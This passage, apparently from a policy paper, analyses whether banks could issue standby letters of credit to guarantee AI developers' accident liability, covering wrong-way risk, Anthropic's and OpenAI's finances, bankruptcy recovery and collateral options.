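The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners, *Trade Finance and Services* (2015), compares the standby letter with the commercial letter of credit, which pays an exporter when goods ship. Under a commercial letter, the customer usually reimburses the bank at once, and the bank has title to the goods in the meantime. Under a standby, the bank will probably have to wait for repayment, and it typically holds no collateral unless the customer has fully secured the letter.

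A bank also tends to set one limit for everything it has at risk with a customer and divide it among its departments. A $5 billion letter for accident victims would use up part of the limit that the developer might prefer to keep for loans.

A federal regulation, 12 CFR 7.1016, lists what a national bank should consider before issuing a letter of this kind. The letter should have a maximum amount. It should also have an end date, let the bank terminate it, or entitle the bank to demand cash collateral from the customer. The bank should hold full collateral or have a right to reimbursement after it pays. If the letter renews automatically, its terms should let the bank reassess the customer's credit before each renewal.

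Nothing in this list rules out a letter for an AI developer. The list is also compatible with the remedy in the fuel tank rules, which require a bank to pay into a trust before it can withdraw, because the regulation accepts a letter that the bank can end by paying the beneficiary. But the list discourages the long notice periods that would help victims. A bank that must give a year's notice has to judge its customer's credit a year ahead, which is a long time for an AI company.

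An unlimited promise to pay whatever damages a court awards would be much harder to arrange. A separate rule, 12 CFR 7.1017, allows a national bank to act as an ordinary guarantor only if it has a substantial interest of its own in the transaction, holds a segregated deposit large enough to cover everything it might owe, or is guaranteeing a customer's financial obligations up to an amount that is "reasonably ascertainable". Nobody can ascertain the damages from an accident before it happens, or work out how large a deposit would cover them. Victims can therefore expect a fixed sum from a bank, however large the harm.

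A credit officer would want a fixed maximum, enough past experience to estimate how often beneficiaries draw, and a customer whose ordinary cash flow could repay a draw and who is likely to survive whatever causes one. The factory in Vietnam does reasonably well on all of these. Its letter stops at $2 million. Its bank has seen many buyers miss invoices and knows roughly how often it happens. The factory's sales would normally cover the debt, and a missed invoice may mean only that it is short of cash for a month or is disputing the tools.

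In the International Chamber of Commerce's Trade Register, which pools default records from large international banks, yearly default rates for guarantees and standby letters of credit have been well below 1 percent. The records come from companies such as exporters and contractors. They are good evidence about those customers, but they include no data on liability for AI accidents.

A bank may accept a customer with a weak balance sheet. The OCC describes commodity traders who earn margins of 1 to 3 percent and commonly owe seven to ten times their tangible net worth. Banks finance them because the sale of the oil or coffee repays the loan. The banks also require monthly accounts and monthly statements that the trader is complying with the loan's conditions. A bank could, and probably should, require the same reports from an AI developer, but after an accident there would be no cargo whose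 sale could repay the bank.

### Expected loss and wrong-way risk

Expected loss is the amount exposed, times the chance that the customer does not repay, times the share the bank then loses. With a standby letter, two things have to happen before the bank loses anything: the beneficiary draws, and the customer fails to reimburse the bank. If *A* is the amount of the letter, *d* the yearly chance of a draw, *f* the chance that the developer fails to reimburse the bank after a draw, and *s* the share lost, then

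expected loss = *A* × *d* × *f* × *s*

Suppose a bank issues a $10 billion letter with a 1 percent yearly chance of a draw, and would lose 60 percent of what it paid out if the developer defaulted. To estimate *f*, its analysts might look up how often companies with similar credit default in an ordinary year. If that is about 1 percent, and defaults are independent of accidents, the expected loss is $10 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.6, or $0.6 million a year, which is tiny relative to the $10 billion guaranteed.

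The analysts have made a serious mistake if the accident that makes the bank pay also tends to ruin the developer, leaving it unable to repay the bank. This is called wrong-way risk. If the accident ruins the developer half the time, *f* is 50 percent and the expected loss is $30 million a year, fifty times as much, even though accidents are no more common than before.

An AI accident could ruin a developer in several ways at once, even before any court awards damages. Business customers may switch to a rival's model within days. A regulator may order the developer to take its model offline, which stops the revenue. Investors who were going to pay for next year's computing may decide to wait. The share the bank loses could also rise, because any collateral the developer had pledged might be worth less after the accident. If that share were 90 percent instead of 60, the $30 million would become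 $45 million.

Here is the yearly expected loss on the same $10 billion letter for a range of assumptions, with 60 percent lost on default:

| Yearly chance of a draw | Developer fails in 1% of draws | In 10% of draws | In 50% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.06 million | $0.6 million | $3 million |
| 1% | $0.6 million | $6 million | $30 million |
| 5% | $3 million | $30 million | $150 million |

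The largest figure is 2,500 times the smallest, and a bank would find very little in a developer's accounts to help it choose between them. The averages also don't show the outcome that would alarm the bank's directors, a loss of $6 billion in a single year.

Changing the letter's trigger would not reduce the bank's expected loss, because it would not change how often an accident and the developer's failure occur together. Suppose the 1 percent is the chance of an accident serious enough to justify a $10 billion claim, and the developer fails after half of such accidents. If the bank must pay after every such accident, the chance of a draw is 1 percent and the developer fails in half of the draws. If the bank must pay only when the developer has not paid, the chance of a draw falls to about 0.5 percent, but the developer fails in nearly all of the draws. The expected loss is $30 million either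 way.

Ordinary standby letters also carry some wrong-way risk, since the Ohio seller draws when the factory has not paid. A bank can accept this because the chance of a draw is close to the factory's chance of default, which the bank can estimate fairly well from the factory's accounts. For an AI developer, an accident is an additional cause of default, and it does not show up in the developer's accounts until it has happened.

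The size of the accident matters as much as its frequency. After a smaller accident, a developer with $200 billion in cash could reimburse the bank for a $10 billion draw and carry on. The same developer might not survive an accident that caused $300 billion of harm, though the draw would still be $10 billion. The bank's wrong-way risk therefore depends heavily on how much money the developer has.

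### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic is the easiest standalone developer to examine because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its draft prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, but its net loss was $80 billion. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company must record the increase as a loss. If Anthropic had sold a note for $1 billion and the shares it converted into were now worth $4 billion, the company would record a $3 billion loss without paying out any cash. Mowshowitz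 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes had in effect already converted. A lender can therefore largely ignore the $80 billion loss.

Without that charge and several others, including the cost of paying staff in shares, Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. It collected $3.93 billion in cash from its operations and spent $482 million on equipment and other capital items, which left about $3.45 billion. At that pace, repaying a $10 billion draw out of spare cash would take nearly a year and a half. The pace is unlikely to last. According to EconoTimes' *Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating* (2026), Anthropic warns in the filing of heavy cash outflows for the foreseeable future, because it must pay for computing capacity before earning anything from it.

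For now, a bank would be more reassured by the money Anthropic has already raised. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026), the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September. Anthropic (2026) then announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from the public share sale, and it sold a further $26.0 billion of shares to seven technology companies. The total is about $264.2 billion before the costs of the sale.

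However, Anthropic has contractual commitments of $900.9 billion through 2045, mostly for computing. Radar Digital reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. This is much slower than some of the reaction suggested. The total alarmed some investors, and one bond fund manager spoke of Anthropic spending $900 billion over the next two years. The commitments are future bills for services and facilities, and most are not debts that Anthropic owes today. About $186.2 billion is in contracts with unmet conditions or termination rights, but much of the rest is binding whether or not Anthropic needs the capacity. Tully counted seven large contracts in the October filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value.

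A bank could do a crude test with these numbers. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose it stays at that level for the seventeen quarters to the end of 2030, and Anthropic raises no more money. Then suppose instead that an accident halves revenue from the start:

| To the end of 2030 | Revenue stays level | Revenue halves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and credit, including the share sales | $264.2 billion | $264.2 billion |
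| Revenue | $289.0 billion | $144.5 billion |
| Commitments due | $451.6 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Left for salaries and everything else | $101.6 billion | $42.9 billion short |

The test overstates Anthropic's risk in some ways, because the company's revenue has been growing very quickly and it could escape some of the contracts. It understates the risk in others, because part of the $146.6 billion is credit that lenders might not advance after an accident, and the second column leaves out damages. Still, the test shows how fixed commitments create wrong-way risk. A company that could cut its costs as its customers left might survive losing half its revenue, but Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of its computing.

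The timing is better for the bank than for victims. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments in the next twelve months and more than three times that in cash and credit. If a trustee drew $10 billion in the spring of 2027, Anthropic could very probably reimburse the bank at once, unless the accident were enormous. For a one-year letter issued today, the chance that Anthropic would fail to reimburse the bank looks much closer to the 1 percent in the worked example than to the 50 percent. But in 2027 Anthropic could also pay most victims itself, so they would have less need of the guarantee. By 2031 it may have spent the cash on data centres, and a bank that can choose each year whether to renew would then be thinking about stopping.

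### What the rating agencies have concluded

A bank would assess a developer's credit itself, but it would also look at published ratings. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, gave Anthropic its first known rating in June 2026. The rating was BB+, one notch below investment grade.

KBRA's BB+ rating is weak evidence, in either direction, of whether Anthropic could repay a large draw, because KBRA had little financial information. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026) summarizes documents seen by the Financial Times. Anthropic supplied its revenue, adjusted operating income and a second-quarter forecast, but not its free cash flow or EBITDA, a common measure of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. KBRA estimated both and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese account of the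 same documents, adds that KBRA gave the rating a stable outlook and that Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June. Until then, Anthropic had financed its computing through special-purpose companies and partners with better credit.

Expectations for Anthropic's credit rating fell over the autumn. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings. By late October, according to EconoTimes, the investment firm Blackstone was telling its own investors that Anthropic might not get one, though it had earlier expected Anthropic to succeed. The warning was notable because Blackstone was arranging to finance chips for Anthropic and had good reason to hope for a good rating. After the share sale, *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (International Business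 Times, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that bond investors expected a junk rating. They were worried about Anthropic's spending commitments and whether it would earn enough cash to meet them.

Radar Digital confirmed that none of the three major agencies had rated Anthropic by November 23. The managers of large bond funds expected a rating in the BB range, either matching KBRA's or a notch or two below it. A bank could still issue a letter to a company with that rating, since banks lend to BB companies every day, but a large unsecured letter would be hard to justify. Some of the banks needed to share a $5 billion letter might not take part.

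A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company is to miss payments on its debts for any reason, but a bank issuing an accident letter needs to know how likely the company is to miss payments once a serious accident has happened. Two companies could both deserve BB+, one because it earns steady profits but owes a great deal, and the other because it has plenty of cash but a small chance of sudden ruin. The second would be a much worse customer for this letter.

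### OpenAI

OpenAI would be a harder customer to approve. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent more than $2 for every $1 it received. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the same quarter was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz, so it covered its running costs by the measure both companies prefer.

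With a loss of that size, OpenAI could not repay a draw from its operations. It would have to use cash that investors had already put in, or sell new shares just after causing a disaster. A bank asked to promise $5 billion does not want its repayment to depend on whether investors will buy shares at such a time, even though many growing companies rely on investors in this way and OpenAI has been extremely good at finding them.

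S&P has already named OpenAI as a key credit risk to Oracle, which supplies it with computing capacity. OpenAI needs that capacity to serve its customers, so it has strong reasons to keep paying Oracle. It would have weaker reasons to reimburse a bank for a payout on a past accident, so a bank should be at least as concerned about being repaid as S&P is about Oracle being paid.

### Laboratories with rich parents

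Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent, Alphabet, has long had a higher credit rating than most large banks. The OCC describes a bank that issues a letter of credit as substituting its own creditworthiness for its client's, and in Google's case the bank's would usually be lower. A bank would gladly issue the letter, but victims would gain little from the bank's credit. They might still gain from the letter's terms, because a bank must pay within days of receiving the right documents, while Google could defend a lawsuit for years.

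The group's wealth helps victims only if the companies that hold it have to pay. Under American law, a parent company, like any other shareholder, generally does not owe its subsidiary's debts. The parent can be liable if it signed a guarantee or caused the harm through its own actions. A court may also disregard the separation between the companies if the subsidiary was little more than a sham, but courts do so reluctantly.

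This problem is not urgent with Google at present, because Google sells its Gemini models itself, so victims could probably sue the same company that earns the advertising revenue. But any rich group could put its riskiest models into a separate subsidiary with modest assets, and strict liability for catastrophes would give it a reason to. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH bill would extend liability to a parent that has day-to-day managerial authority over the work, but a parent that left daily decisions to its subsidiary's managers might avoid it.

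Requiring a bank's letter would indirectly counter this manoeuvre. A bank asked to back a thinly funded subsidiary would refuse unless the parent signed the agreement to reimburse it. The parent would then owe the bank whatever victims drew, and could no longer avoid that debt by letting the subsidiary fail. Wrong-way risk would shrink too, because an accident at the laboratory would be much less likely to ruin the whole group. A regulator could get most of this benefit more cheaply by requiring the parent's own written guarantee.

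Wealthy shareholders are much less useful to a bank than a wealthy parent company. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other companies bought the $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale, and those shares generally carry no votes. Owning them would not make any of the seven liable for damages Anthropic owed. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing and would lose a large customer if it failed, so they might well rescue it. But they would decide that after the accident, and a bank cannot count a possible rescue as a source of repayment.

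### What better accounts would change

Time and disclosure will solve some of the problems that make standalone developers difficult customers. KBRA had to guess at Anthropic's cash flow in June, but by the end of October anyone could look it up. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, so in five years a bank will be able to see how its revenue changed in any recession or after any loss of its technical lead. OpenAI will have to publish quarterly accounts too if it lists its shares. More information won't necessarily improve ratings. Investors became more pessimistic about Anthropic's credit during the weeks when they learned the most about it.

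A bank cannot get a record of losses from a developer's accounts. Banks know how often buyers miss invoices because they have seen many missed payments. Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years without an accident large enough for a draw on the guarantee. If each developer's true yearly chance of such an accident were 5 percent, a decade without one would have only about an 8 percent chance, so a bank could reasonably conclude that the risk was lower. But that chance would be 61 percent if the true figure were 1 percent, and 95 percent if it were 0.1 percent. The bank therefore could not confidently tell which of the top two rows of the expected loss table applied. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so the early years of the record would describe models no longer in use.

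Good accounts would not remove wrong-way risk either. PG&E, the largest electric utility in California, had more than a century of history, millions of customers who could not easily leave and investment-grade ratings at the start of January 2019. By the end of that month it had filed for bankruptcy because it expected wildfire claims that could exceed $30 billion. A bank that studied its revenue would have found nothing wrong. An AI developer's customers can leave more easily than PG&E's could, and its main assets may lose value faster than power lines do.

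A bank can reduce wrong-way risk somewhat by requiring the developer to hold a minimum amount of cash, limit the computing contracts it cannot cancel, or let outside specialists test its models before release. A cash requirement makes the developer more likely to survive a moderate accident and repay the bank. Safety testing can make accidents rarer, but the bank would have to pay experts to interpret the results and rely on tests that have no record of predicting claims. Most credit officers would probably prefer collateral.

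## How the bank recovers its money from the developer

A bank's right to repayment comes mainly from the reimbursement agreement that the developer signs before the bank issues the letter. The agreement sets how soon the developer must repay a draw, what collateral it pledges, what it promises about its finances, and what it must do if its credit weakens. A dispute over the agreement cannot delay payment to victims.

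### Repaying the draw

Article 5 would give the bank a right to repayment even if the agreement didn't mention one. Under section 5-108, in the version the New York State Senate publishes, the developer must reimburse the bank in immediately available funds by the day the bank pays. The bank has at most seven business days to examine the documents, so a developer facing a $10 billion draw would have little more than a week to find the money. The developer could instead negotiate to have the draw become a loan repayable over several years. It would then be less likely to fail for lack of cash, but the bank would be lending to a company in the middle of a disaster.

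The statutory claim is also unsecured, and LexisNexis' *Standby Letters Of Credit* (2019) warns that a bank will probably collect little on it if the customer files for bankruptcy. With a commercial letter of credit, the bank can at least keep the bill of lading, the document that controls the goods, until the importer pays or arranges credit. Article 5 also gives a bank an automatic security interest in the documents it receives (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-118*). That interest is valuable when the documents control goods, but after an AI accident the bank would hold only a trustee's draft and perhaps a regulator's certificate, which have no resale value.

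### Covenants and calls for cash

Covenants, which are the customer's promises about its own conduct, let a bank act before a draw. A developer might promise to hold at least $30 billion in cash, or not to pledge its assets to anyone else. If it breaks a promise, the agreement usually entitles the bank to demand cash collateral for the full amount of the letter, even if no victim has made a claim yet. Many agreements give the bank the same right if a rating agency downgrades the customer.

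A demand for cash collateral can worsen the financial trouble that prompted it. The insurance group AIG had agreed to post more collateral to its trading partners if its credit rating fell. The three main rating agencies downgraded it on September 15, 2008, and its partners demanded billions of dollars that it did not have. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion. A developer that had just caused an accident would face the same kind of demand while it was losing customers.

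The bank may also lose collateral that it takes shortly before the developer files for bankruptcy. If an insolvent company pays or gives collateral to an existing creditor within 90 days before filing, the court can often reverse the transfer as a preference. This rule is meant to stop a failing company from favouring some creditors over others.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion and spends $3 billion a month more than it earns, and a covenant lets its bank demand $10 billion of collateral once the developer's cash falls to a set level. If that level is $30 billion, the developer posts the collateral now and still has enough cash for more than six months. If it is $15 billion, the demand comes five months later and leaves the developer with $5 billion, which lasts less than two months. A bankruptcy court might then make the bank return the $10 billion. The bank therefore wants the level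 set high, while the developer wants it set low or wants no covenant at all. A cash level is probably a better trigger than a credit rating because anyone can see cash falling month by month, but neither trigger helps if the accident comes without warning.

### Taking over the victims' rights

A bank that has paid also acquires the rights of the party it paid, through what lawyers call subrogation. Section 5-117 treats the bank as if it had guaranteed the developer's debt (New York State Senate, *Subrogation of issuer, applicant, and nominated person*). These rights arise only when the bank pays, so it can't invoke them earlier as a reason to refuse payment, whatever the parties have agreed.

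Subrogation adds little against the developer, because injured people's claims are normally unsecured, like the bank's own claim for reimbursement, but it may be worth more against other companies. Suppose two developers worked on the model that caused the harm, and a law like the ARCH bill made each liable for all of it. If the bank's customer failed, the bank might use the victims' claims to recover part of its money from the other developer.

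The bank may have to wait, though, because a guarantor ordinarily takes over a creditor's rights only after the creditor has been paid in full. In the chemical plant example, the banks paid $5 billion towards $8 billion of claims, so they might have to wait until the victims had collected the other $3 billion.

Naming a trustee as beneficiary further complicates recovery, because the trustee has suffered no injury and so has no claim for damages to pass on to the bank. The trust could solve this by asking each victim to assign the bank a part of their claim equal to the payment they receive. The bank's part would rank behind anything the victim is still owed.

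### If the developer is bankrupt

A developer's bankruptcy does not normally stop the trustee from drawing on the guarantee. The bankruptcy court controls the developer's property, but the bank pays with its own money under its own promise. American courts have generally treated letters of credit and their proceeds as outside the bankrupt company's estate.

Letters issued just before bankruptcy can be an exception. In *In re Compton Corp.* (1987), an oil company already owed a supplier for a delivery when its bank, which held collateral from the company, issued a standby letter in the supplier's favour. Creditors forced the company into bankruptcy the next day, and the supplier later drew about $570,000. The federal appeals court accepted that the bank had paid with its own money. But it reasoned that the oil company had in effect used its collateral to favour one old creditor, and that the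 supplier could have to give up what it had gained. People injured before a developer obtained its letter could face the same argument, so a regulator should require the letter before the model is released.

The bank then has to compete with the developer's other creditors. Suppose that after an accident the developer has $20 billion in assets left. It owes victims $30 billion and suppliers, landlords and lenders another $50 billion, all unsecured. Without a letter, creditors would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $7.5 billion.

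If the bank has issued a $10 billion letter with no collateral, it pays the victims $10 billion. The developer then owes the victims $20 billion and the bank $10 billion. Total claims are still $80 billion, so the developer still pays 25 cents on the dollar. The victims get $10 billion from the bank and $5 billion from the developer's assets, twice what they would have received without the letter. The bank recovers $2.5 billion and loses $7.5 billion.

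The bank could recover less than this under section 509 of the Bankruptcy Code, which puts anyone who shares liability for a debt, and has paid part of it, behind the original creditor until that creditor is paid in full. Courts have disagreed about whether the issuer of a letter of credit shares its customer's liability, since the issuer's promise to pay is independent of the customer's debt. If a court decided that the issuer did share it, the bank's $2.5 billion would also go to the victims. A bank would price the letter to reflect that risk, or ask for collateral so that its recovery did not depend on the court's decision.

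### What the credit line's lenders already hold

Before taking collateral from Anthropic, a bank would have to check what the company has promised its current lenders. Anthropic has a revolving credit line, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to $15 billion. Morgan Stanley led the arrangement, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October* also names Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. These are among the few banks large enough to lead a $10 billion letter of credit covering accident liability, and they may already have used part of their credit limits for Anthropic.

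董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*, gives the main terms from the prospectus. The credit line runs for five years and replaces one of about $3 billion. The lenders have guarantees and security interests, which they must release if at least two major agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. Anthropic would pay interest at 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark if it were rated A, and 1.25 points above it if rated BBB-.

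These banks asked for security even though Anthropic had several times more cash than it could borrow from them. They may only have been following convention, since banks commonly take security from companies without investment-grade ratings. Still, a bank would probably ask for at least as much security on a letter of credit that it expects to pay after a catastrophe. Until the existing lenders release their security, the bank issuing the letter would rank behind them on those assets, and their agreement may restrict what else Anthropic can pledge.

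The release clause would be a poor fit for an accident letter. Ordinary lenders can give up collateral when a company becomes stronger, because a strong company will probably repay them. But an accident can ruin a company with a good rating, as happened to PG&E after the wildfires. If the letter included the clause, the bank would return its collateral once the developer became stronger and might be unsecured when an accident happened.

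### What a developer could pledge

Cash is the best collateral for this purpose because its value doesn't depend on the developer's reputation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion of cash and cash equivalents on June 30, 2026. If Anthropic deposited part of that with the issuing bank and pledged the account, the bank could use it to cover a draw on the guarantee. If Anthropic were already bankrupt, the bank would need the court's permission to take the money but could expect to get it eventually. The drawback for the developer is that it can't spend the pledged money on computing or salaries.

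A company with steady sales usually offers its receivables, the invoices its customers have not yet paid, as collateral. If Anthropic's customers took thirty days on average to pay, they would have owed it about $5.5 billion at any time in the third quarter of 2026. Banks normally lend somewhat less than the face value of such invoices. After a catastrophe, customers who had suffered losses would withhold payment and claim compensation, and the rest might buy less the following month. If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, the bank's claim would generally not extend to new invoices. Receivables might cover a small part of a $10 billion draw if the bank collected quickly.

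Chips would be more useful to a bank, because another company could run its own models on them. Their value falls as newer chips appear, and it would fall faster if the accident led governments to restrict AI generally, but an accident at one developer would not by itself make its chips worthless. But Anthropic does not own many of the chips it relies on. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate financing company that bought chips from Google with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) describes a second deal that uses a new financing company in the same way, with the first deliveries due in 2027. The lenders to these companies have the first claim on the chips. According to 董, Anthropic's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50 billion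 to $321 billion in the six months to the end of June.

Leasing also creates creditors who compete with the bank for the developer's other assets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic can pay rent on chips by giving Broadcom, a chip supplier, up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9 percent, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. According to 董, Anthropic could borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet in convertible notes. The holders will probably want shares if Anthropic prospers, but if it has just caused a catastrophe, they would rather stay creditors and would share the remaining assets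 with the bank, unless their notes rank below the bank's claim.

Model weights are probably a frontier developer's most valuable creation, but they would make poor collateral. A general claim on the company's assets may already cover them. To sell them after a default, the bank would need a buyer with enough chips to run the model and engineers who understood it. The buyer of a model that had just caused deaths would also take on the risk of it causing more, possibly under a law making the new owner strictly liable. Officials might also forbid its use. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models, as in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to train facial recognition. A developer's other models might keep some value if only one had the fault, but related models often share training data and methods, and all of them would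 be out of date within a year or two.

### SoftBank's loan against OpenAI shares

A developer gains nothing by pledging its own unissued shares, since they are only a claim on the company that has just failed to pay. But its shareholders could pledge their shares, and banks have recently had to value such shares.

In spring 2026, the Japanese investment group SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion against its stake in OpenAI. Several lenders balked because the shares were unlisted and hard to value, and in May SoftBank cut its target to as little as $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). By June the smaller loan had also stalled over valuations, according to The American Bazaar's *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing* (2026). In July SoftBank raised its target back to $10 billion and offered its own guarantee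 for the loan.

The lenders accepted in August. 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026) reports that they included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Mizuho, and that the loan was for two years. If OpenAI's preferred shares fell sharply in value, the borrower might have to add cash collateral or repay early.

The lenders were evidently more comfortable with SoftBank's credit than with OpenAI's shares. Earlier in the year, other lenders had provided $40 billion to SoftBank without any collateral, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Yet lenders would not advance $10 billion against OpenAI shares without a promise from SoftBank. They were worried about the shares even in ordinary conditions, and shares pledged for an accident letter would need to hold their value after OpenAI had caused a catastrophe.

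Listing the shares solves part of the problem, because a bank can look up the price of Anthropic shares and sell them on any trading day. But the price would fall after an accident, probably before the bank could sell many shares. The bank also couldn't take control of the company and rescue it by seizing ordinary shares, because, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and a separate trust can choose most of the directors.

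A rich shareholder's promise to reimburse the bank would be worth much more to the bank than the shareholder's shares in the developer. The SoftBank loan suggests that banks would issue a large letter of credit if they had such a promise. But the shareholder would have to be willing to take on the developer's liability, which shareholders normally avoid.

### Texaco and Trump

Rich defendants facing very large court judgments have tested how much backing they can find. A defendant who appeals usually has to post a bond, or the winner can start collecting straight away. If the appeal fails and the defendant doesn't pay, the surety that issued the bond has to, so it must consider how to recover its money from the defendant, just as a bank would.

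In November 1985 a Texas jury found that Texaco had wrongly interfered with Pennzoil's agreement to buy part of Getty Oil. It awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages. With interest, the judgment came to about $11 billion. In *Pennzoil v. Texaco* (1987), the US Supreme Court put the bond that Texas law required at more than $13 billion and accepted that Texaco could not have posted it. According to findings the Court quoted, Texaco's share price had dropped, its credit rating had fallen, and crude oil suppliers had refused to sell to it on the usual terms, all before Pennzoil had collected anything.

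Texaco persuaded a federal court to block collection while it appealed. A Texas appeals court cut the punitive damages to $1 billion before the Supreme Court overturned the federal court's order on April 6, 1987. Texaco filed for bankruptcy six days later, although it had roughly $35 billion of assets. It settled with Pennzoil for $3 billion that December, left bankruptcy the following spring and paid its other creditors in full.

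A bank that had backed Texaco for $3 billion would very likely have got its money back, because Texaco's oil fields and refineries kept producing after the verdict. Texaco just couldn't raise $13 billion of security at short notice. After a moderate accident, an AI developer might also have a sound business but no ready cash, and a letter arranged in advance could prevent a needless bankruptcy.

The civil fraud case against Donald Trump shows why the type of collateral matters. In February 2024 a New York judge ruled that Trump and other defendants had inflated the value of their properties and ordered them to pay about $464 million, including interest. Most of Trump's wealth was in real estate. In March his lawyers told the appeals court that, after approaching about thirty sureties, they had found it practically impossible to get a bond for the full sum. The insurance broker Gary Giulietti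 said in a sworn statement that sureties would not accept real estate as collateral and would want cash or similar assets worth about 120 percent of the judgment, or $557 million.

Giulietti was giving evidence for the defendants, and the state attorney general's office disputed it, arguing that several sureties could have shared the bond and that sureties might have refused the properties because their true value was in doubt. The appeals court cut the bond to $175 million, which Knight Specialty Insurance provided. Knight's collateral was $175 million in a brokerage account, and after the attorney general questioned the bond, the parties agreed to keep that money in cash under Knight's control. In August 2025 the appeals court threw out the whole monetary penalty as excessive but upheld the finding of fraud, and the attorney general appealed.

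If sureties would not accept office buildings as collateral, which appraisers value every day, they would be very unlikely to accept model weights. But bank guarantees for AI developers are somewhat easier to obtain than this comparison suggests. A surety issues an appeal bond after a court has ruled against its customer, so it has perhaps an even chance of having to pay. A bank that guarantees a developer's liability before any accident might face a 1 percent chance a year, so it can reasonably accept less collateral.

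In both cases the required sum became negotiable once nobody would supply it. Texas later went further and limited appeal bonds to $25 million or half the defendant's net worth, whichever is less. A legislature that demanded $50 billion of security from AI developers might face similar pressure.

### No collateral, half or full

A $10 billion letter backed by $10 billion of the developer's cash is close to a cashier's check. If the developer pledges nothing, the bank supplies real credit but loses money when the developer fails, which is when victims most need the letter. The earlier example of a bankrupt developer with $20 billion of assets, $30 billion owed to victims and $50 billion owed to others shows how the loss shifts between the parties. Any pledged cash comes out of the $20 billion.

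| Billions of dollars, except where stated | No letter | No collateral | 50% collateral | 100% collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pledged to the bank | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Assets left for unsecured creditors | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Cents each receives on the dollar | 25 | 25 | 20 | 14.3 |
| Total received by victims | 7.5 | 15 | 14 | 12.9 |
| Total received by other creditors | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.1 |
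| Bank's loss | None | 7.5 | 4 | 0 |

Without collateral, victims receive another $7.5 billion under the letter, all of it from the bank. With full collateral, they receive another $5.4 billion, all of it at the expense of the developer's other creditors. The bank adds new money only to the extent that it loses money itself. No drafting can change this, because somebody has to bear the loss once the developer's own assets are gone.

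Full collateral still helps victims. It puts them ahead of landlords and chip suppliers, who could have protected themselves by charging more or asking for a deposit. It also stops the developer from spending the money before an accident. If, without a letter, the developer had spent the $10 billion on computing, it would have had only $10 billion of assets left, and victims would have received $3.75 billion instead of $12.9 billion. A trust fund would provide both benefits equally well.

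The dilemma is also less severe when the developer survives. If it is solvent but disputes the claims, or is short of cash as Texaco was, a bank without collateral can pay the victims within days, years sooner than the developer would have, and recover everything later. A letter without collateral is therefore most practical for a developer that could withstand an accident of the size the letter covers, although such a developer would eventually have paid the victims anyway.

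With half collateral, $5 billion of pledged cash lets victims draw $10 billion. In a smaller accident with only $4 billion of valid claims, the pledged cash covers everything the bank pays out, provided the trustee draws in instalments. The bank can still lose $4 billion in a large accident, which gives it a reason to check how carefully the developer tests its models that a bank with full collateral almost entirely lacks.

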